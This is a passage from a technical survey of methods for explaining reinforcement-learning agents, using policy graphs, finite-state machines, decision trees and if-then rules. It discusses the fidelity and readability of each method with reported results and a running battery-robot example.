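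The resulting chain gives the robot a 10% chance of turning back one step after it leaves the charger, although the robot always goes right for exactly ten steps. The chain's average is also ten steps, but the probability of exactly ten is only 0.9⁹ × 0.1, or 3.9%, and the probability of more than ten is 35%. The chain also does not track the robot's progress, so when the robot has one push left, it still predicts ten more steps on average.

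Some other predictions are still correct after the grouping. In the long run, the chain goes right two-thirds of the time, as the robot does. The one-step prediction is also exact for a state picked at random from the right-going group. Two steps ahead, however, the chain gives an 83% chance that the robot is going right, when the true figure is 80%. Five steps ahead, it gives 72%, when the true figure is 50%.

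Finer groups reduce the error, but slowly. If the graph also separates states in cell 5 from the rest, the probability of exactly ten steps rises only from 3.9% to 6.0%. To remove the error, the graph would have to separate all states with different futures. Any two of the robot's 15 states differ in their action or in the number of steps before the next change of direction, so the exact graph needs 15 nodes, one for each state, and is no simpler than the full list of states.

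In the manufacturing task, Topin and Veloso compared the graph's predicted actions with the agent's true actions for increasing numbers of steps. When the ingredients always disappeared, the predictions were consistently correct, because the states in each group actually had the same future. When ingredients sometimes survived by chance, accuracy fell gradually as the number of steps increased.

A graph's fidelity therefore depends on both whether each node gives the agent's action and whether the arrows give the right probabilities for what follows over a stated number of steps. The robot's graph has the right action in all 15 visited states, yet it gives the loop that the robot actually follows a probability of about 0.3%. A change in the environment, such as a longer corridor, can also make the probabilities on the arrows wrong even though the agent's rule stays the same.

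### Clusters with labels in words

A node defined by feature values can be hard to match to a situation on the screen. *CAPS* (McCalmon, Le and colleagues, 2022) addresses this by naming each node in English. The user first supplies simple statements about the task, such as "car moves right", and the method records fewer than 500 steps of the agent's behaviour.

CAPS forms the groups with a clustering algorithm called CLTree, which scatters artificial points evenly among the recorded ones and grows a decision tree to separate the two, so that regions dense with real data become clusters. CAPS includes the agent's action and value with each state, so that clusters reflect behaviour as well as position. Cutting the tree at different heights gives graphs of different sizes. CAPS picks the height with the lowest sum of three terms: an error in the predicted values, the average uncertainty about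 the agent's action within a cluster, and a penalty for each extra node. The error term compares a cluster's average value with the discounted value of the clusters that follow, but leaves out the reward earned in between. Even a perfect graph would therefore have an error in a task that gives a reward at every step.

CAPS includes a statement in a node's label if it is true in more than a set share of the node's states. An earlier method by Hayes and Shah required the statement to be true in all of them, and McCalmon and colleagues found that this often left a node with no label. CAPS joins statements that exclude each other with "or", and joins others with "and" only if they tend to occur together. The drawback is that the labels can be vague. For example, one label for the pole-balancing task describes the cart as on the left or in the middle, and moving left or right, which rules out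 very little.

CAPS also marks as critical the 10% of nodes in which the agent is most certain of its action. Certainty is a weak substitute for how much a mistake would matter, and CAPS always marks some nodes as critical, even if no mistake in the task matters much.

In tests on five small tasks, CAPS graphs predicted the agent's actions about as well as, or better than, two rival graph methods, except in one grid task where Topin and Veloso's method did better. These tests measured only action prediction. McCalmon and colleagues also tested online workers on Mountain Car, a task in which a weak car has to rock back and forth in a valley to gather speed. The workers had to find a scene from the task in a graph and predict the agent's next action. With the CAPS graph, 70% got both answers right, compared with 16% for a graph by Zahavy and colleagues and 3% for Topin and Veloso's. The more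 widely quoted figures of 80% and 10% come from only the 20 slowest workers in each condition. Most of the difference probably comes from the labels, which the rival graphs lacked. Only one of the 39 workers with Topin and Veloso's graph found the right node, while 32 of the 36 who found it in the CAPS graph also predicted the right action.

*A novel policy-graph approach with natural language and counterfactual abstractions* (Liu, McCalmon and colleagues, 2023) extends the method by adding to each node the average number of steps left in the task and the probability of failure. The step count restores some of the timing information that the arrows lose, though only as an average over the node. The failure probability comes from a second neural network, so part of the explanation now depends on another opaque model.

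### Graphs from predicates that people choose

In CAPS, the user's statements affect only the labels, so badly chosen ones can't lower fidelity. Predicate-based policy graphs use such statements to define the nodes. As Saulières describes them, each state is a logical formula, and all situations that satisfy the same predicates share a node. Counting how often each action and transition occurs then gives their probabilities. The method requires no values, rewards or access to the network, so it works on any agent that people can observe.

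Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues (2024) explain in *Intention-aware policy graphs* why choosing predicates is difficult. With too few, the graph cannot express what people want to know. But each added predicate can double the number of nodes, and the recordings may then contain too few visits to a node to estimate its probabilities reliably. This is especially likely for rare situations, which are often the ones that most need explaining.

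A missing predicate also makes the Markov error worse. For example, a robot might carry red parcels to a red door and blue parcels to a blue door through the same hallway. If no predicate represents colour, the hallway states for red and blue parcels map to the same nodes. The graph then gives a robot that has just picked up a red parcel an even chance of arriving at the blue door, however many recordings are used to build the graph.

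Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues use these graphs to test guesses about an agent's aims. A "desire", in their terminology, is a set of nodes together with an action that the agent might want to take there, such as handing over soup when it stands at the counter with a full dish. They first check how often the agent takes the action when it can. They then define the agent's intention in a state s as the probability that it will get to such a node and take the action:

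intention(s) = sum over all paths from s of (probability of the path × probability of the action at its end)

The probability of a path is the product of the probabilities on its arrows, so the error from the Markov assumption affects it too. People choose a threshold above which they attribute an intention to the agent. A high threshold makes explanations more reliable but leaves more of the behaviour unexplained.

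They tried this on Overcooked, a game in which two cooks deliver onion soup together. In one kitchen, an agent often put onions into pots but never delivered soup when it had the chance, which contradicts the natural guess about its aims. Another agent in that kitchen never reached a state in which it could fulfil any of the suggested desires, so the graph could not explain its behaviour at all. Tormos, Gimenez-Abalos and Vázquez-Salceda have published a Python library, pgeon, that builds policy graphs and agents that act from them.

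Two methods from 2026 do not use abstract states. *CausalXRL* fits graphs whose nodes are features and actions and whose arrows represent causal influence. These graphs model the behaviour in the recorded trajectories, not the network's internal reasoning. SySLLM, by Ben-Porat, Amir and others, turns trajectories into structured text and has a language model summarise the agent's goals and strategy. The summary is easier to read than a graph, but it is harder to check against new behaviour because it lacks transition probabilities.

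### Turning a network's memory into a machine

All these graphs group states of the environment. An agent with memory may act differently in two situations that look identical, so the summary must also include its internal state. The natural form is a Moore machine, in which the current state determines the action and each new observation determines the next state. *Solving POMDPs by Searching the Space of Finite Policies* (2013) already uses "policy graph" for this structure, with actions at the nodes and observations on the arrows. Unlike a Markov chain, a Moore machine can run in the agent's place, but it does not predict the observations.

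Suppose the battery robot can see its cell number but has no battery gauge. A machine with seven states reproduces the robot's loop exactly, including the timing. It uses one state for the walk out, five to count the pushes and one for the walk home.

Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018), in *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, extract such machines from recurrent networks, whose memory is a list of continuous numbers:

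1. Run the trained network and record its memory and the features that it extracts from each observation.
2. Train two small networks, called quantised bottleneck networks, to compress these records into codes and reconstruct them. Each element of a code can only be −1, 0 or 1.
3. Insert both into the original network, so that all memory and observations pass through the codes.
4. If the score drops, train the combined network further to match the original's action probabilities.
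5. Run it again, and list every code that occurs and every transition between memory codes.
6. Merge states that lead to the same behaviour, and observations that have the same effect.

In artificial tasks with known solutions, this recovered the smallest correct machine in 11 of 12 settings. Koul and colleagues then applied it to six Atari games. The results below use codes of 64 elements for memory and 100 for observations.

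| Game | Original score | Score after insertion | Score after more training | States before → after merging | Observations before → after merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 | 20 | 21 | 380 → 4 | 374 → 12 |
| Freeway | 21 | 21 | not needed | 1 → 1 | 1 → 1 |
| Bowling | 60 | 60 | not needed | 49 → 33 | 1 → 1 |
| Boxing | 100 | 94 | 100 | 1,173 → 13 | 1,167 → 79 |
| Breakout | 773 | 32 | 423 | 1,898 → 8 | 1,874 → 30 |
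| Space Invaders | 1,820 | 520 | 1,335 | 1,495 → 8 | 1,502 → 29 |

Merging did not change the score in any game. The losses in Breakout and Space Invaders came from the codes, which reconstructed rare situations badly. After clearing the first board in Breakout, for example, the player has to press a button to continue, but the machine never did so and the game timed out.

The small machines showed how the agents used memory. In Pong, each observation led to the same next state whatever the current state was, so the agent seemed to need no memory. In Bowling and Freeway, only one observation remained, so the machine played a fixed sequence of actions without using the screen, which in Freeway meant going up at every step.

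The states were harder to interpret, an objection that *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2019) raises against the method. Koul and colleagues had not attempted a full analysis of what the states meant.

### Reading the machines again

Danesh, Koul and colleagues (2021), in *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, found that merging states was part of the problem, because it preserves the machine's behaviour without regard to what its states mean. In Ms. Pac-Man, one state of the merged machine covered frames from both the start and the end of the game, with and without a ghost nearby.

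They therefore went back to the unmerged machines and simplified only the drawings. They replaced each unbranched run of states with a single arrow and unrolled loops that the agent went round only once per visit. This left the decision points, where the next state depends on the observation. A machine for Pong with almost 400 states had only one decision point, which the agent reached once per round and which led to one of three loops.

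To see what drove the choice, Danesh and colleagues compared the frames that led to different loops. The frames were almost identical, but the ball started in a slightly different place in odd and even rounds, and the choice of loop followed that difference. The researchers then removed branches one at a time and kept each removal that did not lower the score. In Pong, a single fixed sequence of actions still won every point.

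The same happened in all seven Atari games tested. One machine for Space Invaders went from 102 decision points to none and still scored 1,820. Agents trained with a newer algorithm, R2D2, gave the same result, although they scored much higher in four games and lower in Bowling. Saliency maps can therefore mislead people, who tend to assume the agent uses the highlighted pixels for a good reason.

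For Pong, this reverses the earlier reading. The merged machine seemed to show an agent that needs only the current frame, but the pruned machine uses memory and ignores the screen. Both can earn a perfect score because these versions of the games are deterministic. The same actions always produce the same frames, so either the current frame or a count of elapsed steps is enough to choose the next action. Recordings of normal play therefore can't show whether the agent relies on the screen or on memory.

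Pruning also changes the policy, as Danesh and colleagues acknowledge. They compare the agent to a driver who chooses between two equally good routes by whether the temperature is odd or even. The driver doesn't need the temperature to choose a good route, but an observer needs it to predict which one the driver will take. A pruned machine is therefore evidence about what the task requires, but it reproduces the agent's behaviour less faithfully than the unpruned one.

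The approach worked best on two simple control tasks with random starts. For pole balancing, pruning left a machine with four states and two decision points that got the full score of 500. It pushes left until the pole's velocity passes a threshold, then pushes right. For a lunar lander, pruning left 1,387 of 1,426 states and 184 of 195 decision points, too many for anyone to follow as a whole.

Atari games with added randomness were harder still, because different episodes went through mostly different states. Danesh and colleagues suggest that the codes may be too crude to show when two situations are alike. Alternatively, the networks may have no compact strategy to extract, and may instead store many action sequences and follow whichever best fits the current observation.

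## Decision trees

With a decision tree, a person can work out the action for any state by answering a few yes-or-no questions.

### How a tree grows and how to read one

The standard algorithm, CART (classification and regression trees), starts with all the labelled states in one group. It splits the group in two with a test on a single feature, such as whether the battery is at or below 5. It tries every feature with every threshold that separates two recorded values, and keeps the test that leaves the actions within the two new groups least mixed. It then splits each new group in the same way, until a group contains only one action or the tree reaches a size limit. Each remaining group becomes a leaf, which outputs the group's most common action.

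The usual measure of how mixed a group is, the Gini impurity, is

1 − (p₁² + p₂² + …)

where each p is the share of the group's states in which the agent takes a particular action. CART compares splits by the average impurity of the two halves, weighted by their size. In the battery robot's 15 visited states, the agent goes right ten times and left five times, so the impurity is 1 − (2/3)² − (1/3)² = 0.44. The best test on the cell number separates cell 5 from the rest and lowers the average only to 0.41. Testing whether the battery is at or below 5 lowers it to 0, which completes the tree after one split. If the actions are quantities such as forces, CART minimises their variance instead, and each leaf outputs an average.

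CART is greedy, meaning it picks each split without considering later ones. Suppose an agent goes left when exactly one of two switches is on. If all four combinations are equally common, testing either switch alone leaves both halves evenly mixed. Neither test therefore scores well on CART's splitting criterion, although testing both in turn would give a perfect tree.

To explain a single decision, a person starts at the top of the tree and follows the test results down to a leaf. The tests along the way give the reasons for the action and show which changes to the state would lead to a different leaf. The effort grows with the tree's depth, but understanding the whole policy requires reading every leaf. Papers report a tree's size as its depth or its number of leaves or nodes. A tree of depth d has at most 2ᵈ leaves, and a tree with L leaves has 2L − 1 nodes, including both tests and leaves.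 Vos and Verwer (2023), in *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes*, limit their trees to depth 3, or eight leaves, but concede that the size at which a tree stops being interpretable is debatable.

### VIPER's trees

Most later work uses VIPER as a baseline. VIPER trains CART on data weighted towards critical states. Bastani and colleagues tested it on Atari Pong, where the trees received the position and movement of the ball and paddle instead of the image. The agent, a deep Q-network, won by the maximum of 21 points. The smallest VIPER tree to match this had 769 nodes, compared with 7,967 for plain DAgger. For a margin of 20 points, VIPER needed 127 nodes, about a sixth as many, and DAgger needed 3,459. A tree with 769 nodes has 385 leaves, too many for most people to read.

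On cart-pole, a tree with three nodes was enough for the full score of 200, so a single test decides which way to push. The tree for the half-cheetah, a simulated running robot with continuous actions, needed 9,757 nodes and earned a return of 4,014, compared with the network's 4,189.

VIPER's advantage over DAgger has not held up for small trees. *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (Marton, Grams et al., 2024) compared VIPER with a simpler DAgger-style method. On a harder, 500-step version of cart-pole, VIPER's trees scored 457 at depth 5 and 480 at depth 8, compared with 446 and 476 for the simpler method. On a lunar-landing task, the simpler method did slightly better at both depths. The large saving on Pong may therefore depend on the task, or on having trees big enough to make use of the weights.

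### Trees that predict Q-values

Linear model U-trees predict how much the agent expects to earn from each action. Liu, Schulte and colleagues (2018), in *Toward Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning with Linear Model U-Trees*, grow one tree per action and put a linear formula at each leaf:

Q = w₀ + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

where the x's are the features of the state. The trees can learn from a live stream of the agent's play. The algorithm stores recent steps at each leaf and adjusts the leaf's weights by gradient descent. If the fit hardly improves, it looks for the split that leaves the least variance in the Q-values, and the new leaves inherit the old weights. A linear formula can replace many leaves with constant values, so the trees are smaller. The algorithm can also record transitions and rewards between leaves, which turns the tree into a graph of abstract states.

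Liu and colleagues compared their method with five others on Mountain Car, cart-pole and the game Flappy Bird. U-trees came closest to the agent's return. An older method, M5, predicted the Q-values more accurately in two of the three tasks, so the most accurate predictions did not give the best performance. The battery robot shows how this can happen. In cell 5 with 6 units left, pushing is worth 32.4 and leaving 31.7. If one tree underestimates pushing by 0.4 and the other overestimates leaving by 0.4, errors of just over 1%, the student leaves too early.

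This problem is severe in small trees. Li and colleagues fitted ordinary regression trees to Q-values and chose the action with the highest prediction. With up to 63 nodes, these trees never scored above 27 on cart-pole, where cloned trees of the same sizes scored between 70 and 191. On Mountain Car and Acrobot, they got the lowest possible score at every size. Q-value trees also make a choice harder to explain, because a person has to evaluate one tree per action and compare the results. But they show how strongly the agent prefers an action, which a tree of actions does not.

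### Soft and oblique trees

A soft tree replaces the yes-or-no test at each node with a probability of going left or right, computed from a weighted sum of the features. Every state reaches every leaf with some probability, and the tree's output is the average of the leaves' outputs, weighted by those probabilities. The output therefore changes smoothly with the feature weights, so gradient descent can train the whole tree at once.

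Soft trees are hard to read because no single path explains the action. In a tree of depth 3, if each test on the most likely path gives that path a weight of 60%, the path's leaf contributes only 0.6³, or 22%, of the output. Hardening the tree, so that each test uses one feature and gives a definite answer, would discard the other 78%. When Marton and colleagues hardened soft trees that they had trained directly by reinforcement learning, the score fell from 500 to 128 on cart-pole and from −310 to −1,343 on a pendulum task. The hardened trees were small, with 16.5 nodes on average. Vos and Verwer left such trees out of their analysis because the trees did no better than random actions.

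Each test in an oblique tree still has a definite answer, but it uses a weighted sum of features. Oblique trees are useful when the boundary between two actions is diagonal. Suppose the robot turned back whenever its battery was no higher than its cell number. An oblique tree would need one test, "battery − cell ≤ 0". An axis-aligned tree would need a separate battery threshold for each of cells 1 to 5, giving it ten leaves. With 100 such cells, it would need 200 leaves.

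*Iterative Oblique Decision Trees Deliver Explainable RL Models* (Engelhardt, Oedingen and colleagues, 2023) compared the two kinds of tree on seven control tasks. Its training method, ITER, resembles DAgger. It starts with 20,000 of the agent's states and each round adds 1,000 states from runs of the best tree so far. The table gives the smallest depth at which a tree reached each task's pass mark. Engelhardt and colleagues set two of the marks themselves.

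| Task | Axis-aligned depth | Oblique depth | Parameters in oblique tree | Weights in agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | 1 | 1 | 9 | 136,710 |
| Cart-pole (500 steps) | 3 | 1 | 7 | 9,155 |
| Cart-pole with swing-up | over 10 | 7 | 890 | 534,534 |
| Lunar lander | over 10 | 2 | 31 | 9,797 |
| Mountain Car | 3 | 1 | 5 | 134,656 |
| Mountain Car, continuous | 1 | 1 | 5 | 732,406 |
| Pendulum | 7 | 5 | 156 | 734,806 |

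The lunar lander has eight state features, so each of the three tests in its tree has eight weights and a threshold, and the four leaves add one action each. Such a tree is short but not easy to understand. The single test for cart-pole is

4.90x − 0.18v + 19.15θ + 1.52ω ≤ −0.0003

where x and v are the cart's position and velocity, and θ and ω are the pole's angle and angular velocity. The sum has no direct physical meaning, and the size of a weight is a poor guide to its importance because the features have different units and ranges. Engelhardt and colleagues therefore changed one weight at a time and measured the effect on the return. For cart-pole, the angle mattered most, and setting the weight of the cart's velocity to zero made no difference. In many other nodes, the feature with the largest weight was not the most important.

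More flexible tests also make it easier to find a wrong explanation. For example, an axis-aligned tree with one test could not express "battery − cell ≤ 0", the wrong rule that data from the robot's loop could not rule out.

Engelhardt and colleagues treat the student's return as a measure of fidelity in the regions that matter for the task. Their results count against this, because many trees scored higher than the agents they copied. In the continuous version of Mountain Car, the tree of depth 1 outscored the agent, and as depth increased, the trees' scores gradually fell back towards the agent's. Engelhardt and colleagues suggest that the deeper trees copied more of the agent's flaws, which would mean that the trees with higher returns were less faithful.

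Using several trees can also improve accuracy. *MoËT* (2019) trains a mixture of trees that specialise in different regions of the state space, with a gating function that sets the weight of each tree. It reports better performance than VIPER, and one can still translate the model into logical formulas for verification. But a reader has to understand the gating function as well as the trees.

### Training a tree directly

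Distillation first trains a network and then fits a tree to it, and the result may be worse than the best tree of that size. To measure the difference, Vos and Verwer computed optimal trees for 13 small decision processes with known transition probabilities. Their method, OMDT, writes the problem as a mixed-integer linear program, which combines yes-or-no variables with continuous ones. The continuous variables give the discounted frequency of each action in each state, and the program maximises the sum of these frequencies weighted by their rewards. The yes-or-no variables choose a feature and threshold for each node and an action for each leaf. A constraint sets the frequency of an action to zero in every state where the tree does not choose it. The solver also computes an upper bound on the return, so it can prove that no better tree of that shape exists.

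Vos and Verwer used an exact optimal policy as VIPER's teacher, so no error came from a badly trained network. Both methods produced trees of depth 3 under a two-hour time limit. In the table, a score of 0 is the return from random actions and 1 is the return from the optimal policy without a size limit.

| Decision process | States | VIPER | OMDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blackjack | 533 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
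| Frozen lake, 4 × 4 | 16 | 0.67 | 0.96 |
| Frozen lake, 12 × 12 | 144 | 0.19 | 0.68 |
| Tiger and antelope | 626 | −0.10 | 0.52 |
| XOR | 200 | 0.34 | 1.00 |
| Noughts and crosses | 2,424 | 0.80 | 0.43 |

Over all 13 processes, OMDT did better in eight, tied in three and did worse in two. It proved its tree optimal in seven.

In the frozen lake task, the agent must cross slippery ice without falling into holes. On the largest lake, the optimal policy often goes through the right-hand side. VIPER used some of its eight leaves to copy the teacher's actions there, but the agent following its tree never reached that side, and the tree had too few leaves left to avoid the holes on the left. OMDT used its leaves only for states its own policy visited.

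Vos and Verwer conclude that imitation is inherently flawed when the student cannot represent the teacher. On XOR, however, a tree of depth 3 can represent the optimal policy exactly. VIPER failed there because CART grows trees greedily and the correct action depends on two features in combination, as in the example of the two switches. A better tree-growing algorithm could therefore close part of the gap without giving up imitation.

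OMDT needs a complete description of the decision process, and its running time can grow exponentially with the size of the problem. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (Topin, Milani and colleagues, 2021) avoids both limits because it uses reinforcement learning to build the tree. Its method, CUSTARD, gives the policy only an upper and a lower bound for each feature instead of the state itself. The robot's policy would start with battery bounds of 0 and 15. It could then take a small penalty to test whether the charge is at or below 5, which would tighten the bounds, or it could move, which would reset them. A policy that depends only on the bounds is exactly equivalent to a decision tree, even if a neural network computes it during training.

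The penalty for each question favours short trees. In a seven-item version of the manufacturing task that Topin and Veloso used for their graphs, CUSTARD and VIPER both earned the best possible return or very close to it. CUSTARD's trees had an average depth of about 4, compared with about 6 for VIPER's, and the difference grew with the number of items. Marton and colleagues object that the extra actions make learning harder, so CUSTARD may only work on very simple tasks.

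SYMPOL trains an ordinary axis-aligned tree by gradient descent. Each node has a score and a threshold for every feature. When the tree chooses an action, each node tests only its highest-scoring feature and rounds the result to yes or no. Rounding has no useful gradient, so the training step uses the gradient of the smooth function underneath. The critic remains a neural network because it doesn't need to be readable.

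| Task | VIPER, depth 5 | VIPER, depth 8 | SYMPOL | Network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole (500 steps) | 457 | 480 | 500 | 500 |
| Acrobot | −77 | −75 | −80 | −72 |
| Lunar lander | −200 | −169 | −57 | 241 |
| Empty room, random start | 0.651 | 0.845 | 0.964 | 0.963 |
| Lava gap, larger grid | 0.456 | 0.801 | 0.953 | 0.760 |
| Fixed goal with lava | 0.954 | 0.954 | 0.939 | 0.951 |

These are averages over five training runs with five test episodes each. SYMPOL's trees averaged 50.5 nodes in the control tasks. Trees distilled with the simpler DAgger-style method averaged 60.3 nodes at depth 5 and 291.6 at depth 8. SYMPOL's advantage was large in some tasks and absent in others. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) argues that the approach would work with any gradient-based reinforcement learning algorithm.

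Reading a tree can reveal a policy's flaw before the policy fails. SYMPOL's policy solved the task with the fixed goal, but its tree contained only rules for following the wall and avoiding lava, and none for finding the goal. When Marton and colleagues moved the goal and the lava, the policy got stuck. Neural networks failed in the same way, but the flaw had not been visible in their weights. After training with random positions, the new tree included tests for the goal.

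### Why a good agent may have no good small tree

Topin and colleagues designed a task, PotholeWorld, in which the best policy is inherently complicated. The agent drives 50 units along a three-lane road and observes only its position. The first lane is safe but gives 10% less reward. The other two give the full reward, but every 1 to 2 units one of them has a pothole that subtracts 5 points. A perfect agent weaves between these two lanes and earns 50 points.

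With potholes 1.5 units apart on average, the road has about 33 of them. Each is equally likely to be in either lane, so the clear lane changes about 16 times. A tree that copies this route needs about 17 leaves, but a tree of depth 3 has only eight. A very small tree does best by staying in the safe first lane, which earns 45. CUSTARD found this solution when its trees had to be shallow, while VIPER's trees copied the lane changes imperfectly and hit potholes. Pruning the perfect tree would not help either, because the perfect agent never stays in the first lane.

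The training algorithm also affects how complicated a policy is, even when the scores are equal. Marton and colleagues trained cart-pole networks with PPO and A2C, and both kinds reached the full score of 500. Trees of depth 8 distilled from the PPO networks scored 476, but those distilled from the A2C networks scored only 223. The researchers suspect that A2C's policies were less settled, but they did not test this.

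On the lunar lander, the form of a tree's tests seems to matter more than whether the tree is trained by imitation or directly. Even SYMPOL's axis-aligned trees scored only −57, while an oblique tree of depth 2 that Engelhardt and colleagues distilled from an agent scored above 200. A small tree's poor score is therefore weak evidence that the agent has no simple strategy, because the strategy may be simple only in terms of features that the tree cannot test.

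### Pruning

Instead of limiting a tree while it grows, one can grow a large tree and cut it back. Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, distilled agents for ten control tasks into trees with up to 1,024 leaves and then tried three ways of shrinking them:

- lowering the maximum depth and replacing everything below it with leaves
- turning a node into a leaf when nearly all its states have the same action
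- removing the nodes that the running policy visits least often

After each cut, they also merged neighbouring leaves with the same action, which does not change the policy.

The third method, called DACP, removes nodes in batches and runs the policy again after each batch. It accepts a cut if the new return passes what Ringer and Tokic call a non-inferiority test. The required return is

min(max(previous return − Δ, floor), ceiling)

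where Δ is the largest loss allowed in one step, the floor is the lowest return allowed at all, and the ceiling is the original return minus Δ. For example, take a tree with a return of 200, a Δ of 10 and a floor of 160. The first cut must leave a return of at least 190. If it leaves 192, the next must leave at least 182, and no cut may take the return below 160. The ceiling prevents a lucky improvement from making the next test too strict. If a batch fails, DACP halves it and tries again, so that it keeps only the nodes it needs. This protects nodes that the policy rarely visits but that prevent a disaster.

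DACP did best in most tasks, but in most tasks every method reached a point after which the return fell sharply. On the continuous lunar lander, DACP reduced the tree from 1,024 leaves to 32 while the return fell from 236.5 to 206.4. At 29 leaves, the return was 185.3. On cart-pole, one of the last pruning steps cut the tree from eight leaves to six without lowering the return. Some trees were poor copies of the agent even before pruning. On half-cheetah, the tree's return was 5,023, compared with the agent's 8,898.

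The lunar-lander result suggests that pruning a large tree can produce small trees that CART does not produce when it grows them under a size limit. The comparison with the trees of Marton and colleagues is uncertain, however, because the action space differs and because Ringer and Tokic used a distillation method by Kohler and colleagues whose original form allows tests on several features at once.

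DACP's non-inferiority test is also weaker than the medical-trial test of the same name, which requires showing that a loss larger than the margin is unlikely given the noise in the data. DACP only compares average returns. On the lunar lander, the spread around these averages was between 91 and 164 points, several times the differences between most steps. One intermediate tree with 116 leaves scored only 137.9, far less than the later tree with 32 leaves.

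For explaining an agent, the more serious problem is that the test does not check whether the pruned tree still agrees with the agent. A cut can pass even if it completely changes the behaviour, as long as the return stays high. Removing the least visited nodes first also removes the agent's responses to rare situations, unless losing them lowers the measured return. Requiring a minimum agreement with the agent, including in rare states, would prevent this but would probably leave larger trees.

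## If-then rules

An if-then rule contains all its own conditions, so a person can read it and check it against the agent without reading the other rules. A leaf of a decision tree makes sense only together with the tests above it. Rules may also overlap, and a set of rules may cover only part of the agent's behaviour, whereas a tree assigns every state to exactly one leaf.

For example, two rules about the battery robot are "if the battery is at 5 or below, go left" and "if in cell 5, go right". Among the visited states, the battery rule is correct in all five that it covers, and the cell rule is correct in five of its six. Each rule is informative on its own, but the two do not yet make a policy, because they disagree in cell 5 with 5 units left and neither applies on the walk out from the charger.

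### Conflicts and gaps

The simplest way to settle a conflict between rules is to put them in order and use the first one that applies. If the battery rule comes first, the robot turns back in time, but if the cell rule comes first, it pushes until its battery is flat. Such an ordering is called a decision list. Its drawback is that a rule is used only when no earlier rule applies, so a reader has to read the first nine rules to know when the tenth is used.

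Alternatively, the rules can vote. Each rule that applies adds a weight, such as its accuracy, to the action it recommends. In cell 5 with 5 units left, the battery rule wins by 100% to 83%. RuleFit, a method for numerical outputs, uses a sum instead. It turns each rule into a feature that equals 1 when the rule applies and 0 otherwise, and fits one linear formula to these features and the original ones. With voting, each rule keeps its own meaning, but choosing an action requires finding every rule that applies.

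A default rule, such as "otherwise, go right" for the robot, usually handles states that no other rule covers. It completes the policy but gives no reason for the action. The rules need no default if the network keeps control and they only describe or restrict it. McCarthy, Nair and colleagues (2022), in *Boolean Decision Rules for Reinforcement Learning Policy Summarisation*, summarised a deep Q-network's behaviour in a grid with lava, using features they designed by hand. They suggest using such rules for debugging and as safety constraints on an agent.

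### Learning rules one at a time

Covering algorithms look for one good rule, set aside the states it covers, and look for the next rule in the rest. CN2, a standard algorithm of this kind, builds each rule by adding one test at a time and keeping the best few candidates at every stage. It stops when too few states remain or no candidate is good enough. The usual score for a candidate is

share of states covered × (accuracy in those states − share of all states with that action)

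For the robot's battery rule, this is 1/3 × (1 − 1/3), or 0.22. The score favours general rules. Adding the condition "and in cell 5" would leave the rule just as accurate but lower its score to 0.04, because it would cover only one state.

Ordinary CN2 accepts only one correct action per state, which makes the rules needlessly complicated when several actions are equally good. *Synthesising Reinforcement Learning Policies through Set-Valued Inductive Rule Learning* (Coppens, Steckelmacher and colleagues, 2021) lets each state have a set of correct actions. An action belongs to the set if its probability is at least 90% of the most probable action's. If the agent's probabilities are 40%, 37% and 23%, a rule may recommend either of the first two actions.

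They illustrate the effect on a 20 × 20 grid in which the agent has to reach the top right corner and avoid some mud near the middle. In most cells, going up and going right are equally good. When the researchers picked one at random as the label, CN2 divided the grid into a patchwork. With sets of actions as labels, it needed only two rules: go right until the last column, then go up. These rules don't account for the mud. A later refinement corrects this by splitting the first rule into six.

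The shorter list also describes the agent less exactly. An agent that gives both actions equal probability goes up about half the time in cells where the rules recommend going right. The rules show a good route, but not necessarily one that the agent would take.

The method also depends on what the agent's probabilities mean. Coppens and colleagues chose a training algorithm whose probabilities reflect how likely each action is to be the best. They suggest that the 90% test would also work on Q-values, but it can fail there. On the grid, the agent loses a point at every step, so all Q-values are negative. If the best is −10, the threshold is −9 and no action passes. The robot's Q-values are positive, but in every visited state the Q-value of going left is at least 93% of the highest, because a single wrong step reduces the total reward only slightly. The rule "Always go left" would therefore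 match all 15 labels, even though a robot that followed it would never leave the charger and its small losses would add up.

### Ten rules for Mario

The main test used a level of the Mario AI benchmark in which red coins add reward and green and blue coins subtract it. The agent could press one of five buttons or none. Its 2,400 yes-or-no inputs encoded the contents of the 10 × 10 grid of squares around Mario. For the rules, Coppens and colleagues translated these inputs back into named objects and kept only the upper right quarter of the grid. They also banned "is not" conditions, because the rules were easier to read without them.

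From 50 recorded episodes, the algorithm produced an ordered list of ten rules with at most three conditions each. The second rule, for example, sends Mario right if there is a red coin in front of him and a brick in another particular square. Seven of the ten rules make him jump, and the ninth is superfluous because the default rule after it does the same. With this list, Mario jumps too often to finish the level, which also requires him to move right.

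A second phase adds detail where the rules disagree with the agent:

1. Let the agent play an episode, and note at each step which rule applies and what it recommends.
2. Store each disagreement, with the agent's action as the label, in a training set for the rule that caused it.
3. Add earlier examples that the rule got right, so that the set is balanced.
4. Run the rule search again, starting from the rule's existing conditions.

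The fourth rule recommends a jump if two particular squares are empty. One of its refinements has seven conditions and recommends going right. People can read the ten general rules first, then look up the refinements of any that interest them.

The refined list earned returns similar to the agent's over 50 episodes each, with largely overlapping box plots, whereas the ten readable rules do not play well. However, Coppens and colleagues do not report how many rules the refined list contains, so readers cannot judge how readable it is. The refinement also uses only states from the agent's own episodes, so unlike DAgger, it collects no corrections in states that only the rules would reach.

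### Rules that end in a formula

When the action is a quantity such as a force, rules with fixed outputs can only approximate a smooth response in steps. A rule can instead end in a linear formula, so that the force grows with, say, the angle of a pole. Lopez-Miguel, Eiter and colleagues (2026), in *ORCAID*, extract such rules in five steps:

1. Run the agent and group the visited states into clusters. Draw new states around the cluster centres with random noise, and record the agent's action in each. This prevents the most visited regions from dominating the data.
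2. Grow an oblique tree. At each node, try many random splits, fit linear formulas on both sides of each, and keep the split with the lowest average error, weighted by the number of states on each side. If the error is still too high, improve the split with an evolutionary search.
3. At each leaf, fit one formula per action dimension by least squares. Drop the features that hardly affect the error.
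4. Merge neighbouring regions if one formula fits both well enough, for example if the error in each rises by less than 5%. Join their conditions with "or" and simplify the result.
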